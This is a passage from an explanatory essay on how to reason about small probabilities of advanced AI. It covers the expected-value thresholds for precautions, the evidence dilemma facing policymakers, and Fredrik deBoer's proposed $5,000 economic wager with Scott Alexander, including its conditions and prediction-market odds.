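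The researcher also recalled that in 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer, could do. ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer, came a century later. But the researcher pointed out that Lovelace could have been 99% sure of a long delay and still have left a 1% chance of rapid progress.

Other commenters thought the researcher was too sure of a judgement that many experts reject. Suppose you are 95% confident that today's methods lead nowhere, in which case superintelligence has no chance of arriving within ten years. If you give it a 20% chance in the remaining 5% of cases, your overall estimate is still 1%. One reply was that the same deference would mean taking UFOs or Hindu metaphysics seriously, since many intelligent people believe in them. That comparison is weak, because AGI would break no known law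 of physics and several large companies are trying to build it.

Another objection is that nobody can falsify a claim like "there is a 2% chance of AGI within ten years". If the decade passes without AGI, a person who said 2% can feel as vindicated as one who said 0.002%. This is mostly right, since that outcome is only about 1.02 times as likely on the lower estimate. But the arrival of AGI would be 1,000 times as likely on the higher estimate, so the two claims are not equivalent. The sceptic's 0.002% is just as hard to falsify, and people have to choose some policy in the meantime.

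### What a small probability can justify

The researcher would reject the conclusion even if the chance were 1%. Companies, universities and governments already work on AI safety, so the risk isn't neglected. And nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, or regulate it without banning all AI research.

Suppose a town's old dam has a 1% chance of failing in the next ten years, and a failure would cause $2 billion of damage. The expected loss is $20 million. Better monitoring would cost $2 million and prevent half of all failures, so it would save $10 million on average. A new dam would cost $300 million and save at most $20 million on average. The town should keep the old dam and buy the monitoring, even though everyone correctly believes the dam will almost certainly hold.

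In general, a precaution is worth its cost when

p > C / (r × L)

where p is the chance of the disaster, C is the cost of the precaution, r is the share of the danger it removes and L is the loss if the disaster happens. The monitoring is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 0.2%, and the new dam if it is above 15%. Neither threshold is anywhere near the 50% at which people would start to believe that the dam will fail.

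The researcher objects that r is close to zero for AI, in which case even a cheap precaution is a waste. This is a serious objection to research on machines whose design nobody knows, but it is less convincing against measures that don't depend on the design, such as testing new models before release or protecting them from theft. The point about neglect affects where the next dollar should go, but doesn't show that society should spend nothing. One commenter made this distinction while giving their own money to animal welfare.

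The formula works poorly for human extinction. If L is practically infinite, the threshold falls to practically zero, and any probability seems to justify any sacrifice. A stranger who threatened to destroy the world could then extract any sum from anyone, because the threat always has some tiny chance of being real. Drastic measures also carry large dangers. A permanent ban on AI research, for example, might prevent medical discoveries that would have saved millions of lives. The short argument therefore supports precautions with small downsides well, but it can't show by itself that anyone should stop building AI.

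Product gains matter more for decisions about precautions than for beliefs about the future. If they raise the estimated probability of far greater AI capabilities from 1% to 2%, hardly anyone will change their mind about what to expect, but the amount worth spending on a given precaution doubles.

### Ignorance as a reason for calm or alarm

In 2023 Scott Alexander coined the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the inference that because nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had stressed how unpredictable AI's effects are and argued for going ahead with it. Cowen also had other reasons, including the danger that rival countries would go ahead anyway. The inference is still a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to conclude that a bridge will hold because engineers have no idea whether it will.

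Not knowing what will happen doesn't justify assuming the worst, either. A reader of Alexander's blog mocked that inference by supposing that alien warships are on their way to demolish the Earth and that only advanced AI could stop them. Nobody can prove the warships aren't coming, so by the same reasoning people should build AI as fast as possible.

Giving each possibility an equal chance doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on how people list the possibilities. Disaster gets 50% if the list is "disaster" and "no disaster", but 33% if it is "disaster", "stagnation" and "prosperity". Forecasters also know more about AI than equal chances imply. They know roughly how fast test scores and computing power have grown, and that such knowledge has often misled people about when a distant goal would be reached.

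### The evidence dilemma

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Because AI changes quickly and unpredictably, they often have to weigh a risk before there is much scientific evidence about it. If they act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared when the danger arrives.

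The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them before the law passed. Waiting can also leave very little time to act. Models needed only 14 months to master FrontierMath's hardest problems, less time than a major law usually takes to pass.

One way to soften the dilemma is to decide in advance which evidence will trigger which measure. In the dam example, the town could plan a replacement now and start building if monitoring shows the wall is moving. This works only if the wall starts moving early enough for the town to finish the replacement before the wall breaks. Another way is to make developers show that a new model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must with medicines. That places a legal burden of proof on developers without requiring anyone to believe that the model is dangerous.

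In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects Over the Next Three Years*, deBoer demands visible changes, which he sums up as "prove, don't predict". The dilemma also limits where this rule can apply. A critic of the news media can follow it, but a government that did so would never prepare for anything new, because precautions have to be taken before the event.

### deBoer's wager

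In the same February 2026 post, deBoer made his own prediction, offering to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would remain basically "normal" until 14 February 2029. Kling quotes him in *AI and the Economy* explaining that he chose economic statistics because people can keep redefining words like "AGI" but can't easily argue with an unemployment rate.

deBoer set 17 conditions, which zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, a LessWrong post, lists in full. He loses if any one of them fails. These seven are the most closely connected with work and growth:

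| Measure | deBoer loses if it |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | is above 18% |
| GDP after inflation | falls by more than 30% or rises by more than 35% |
| Labour productivity | grows by more than 8% in any year or 20% in three years |
| S&P 500 share index | falls by more than 60% or rises by more than 225% |
| Jobs in professional and business services | fall by more than 35% |
| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers combined | fall by more than 45% |
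| Jobs in any single official occupational category | fall by 50% or more |

The other ten concern inflation, wages, profits, inequality and similar matters.

Alexander declined the three-year version. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he said his median date for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and such large economic effects might take a few more years. He offered to make the same bet for 2036. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that the bet was still unsettled on 18 February. deBoer called Alexander's answer a motte-and-bailey, which means a retreat from a bold claim to a modest one when challenged.

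The accusation doesn't fit Alexander's published estimates. In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He also gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. If the two estimates are independent, there is only about a 6% chance that AI gains the ability by 2027 and is doing half the jobs less than three years later. deBoer's deadline is even earlier, so by these estimates he should usually win. deBoer has a better case against Alexander's part in the *AI 2027* scenario, which Alexander now considers too early.

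Alexander's counteroffer also has a problem, because he could win in an ordinary economy if the limits stayed the same over ten years. GDP growth of just over 3% a year would be enough to beat deBoer, as would productivity growth of 1.9% a year if the 20% limit applied to the whole period. TBPN Digest puts productivity growth at 2.7% in 2025. A bet for 2036 would therefore need new limits.

### What the wager could settle

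The wager would test only some claims of imminent upheaval. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Most of that range is below deBoer's limit of 18%, so deBoer could win even if unemployment rose as much as Amodei feared. He could also win if professional and business services lost a third of their jobs, more than seven million.

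However, deBoer loses if any of the 17 conditions fails. If each independently had a 97% chance of holding, the chance of all 17 holding would be about 60%. *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a play-money market on Manifold, gave him a 61% chance in late February. In April, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* gave the condition about occupational categories a 71% chance of holding, the lowest of the five conditions with known odds.

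Much of that doubt concerns the bet's wording. Official statistics divide jobs into about two dozen major groups and into hundreds of narrow occupations, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant. One trader pointed out that interpreters and translators have their own occupational code. If AI halved their numbers, deBoer might lose the bet while being right about the economy as a whole. He could also lose if a collapse of the AI boom made the stock market fall by more than 60%, which wouldn't support Alexander's view.

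Economic bets often mix causes in this way. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* describes a $2,000 bet that US unemployment in 2027 will stay below 8%. Manheim, who took the other side, thought unemployment might rise either because AI replaced workers or because AI companies disappointed investors and the market crashed. If he wins, the unemployment rate alone won't show which happened.

A bet on the economy also cannot settle how dangerous AI is. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) responds to Cowen's challenge that people who worry about AI should make predictions others can invest in. He says that the investment advice he has heard from them is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in Nvidia. Both they and AI enthusiasts expect AI to become extremely powerful, so the two groups would buy the same shares, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity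 will die out.

An equal-stakes bet also shows only whether someone thinks an event is more likely than not. If deBoer had a 61% chance of winning, as Manifold estimated, Alexander would be right to refuse equal stakes but should accept if deBoer put up two dollars for every dollar Alexander did. Someone who supports precautions because of a 1% risk would need odds better than 99 to 1 to bet on the event happening. Turning down deBoer's $5,000 bet is therefore consistent with taking the risk seriously, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance and still refuse an even bet that the house will burn down.
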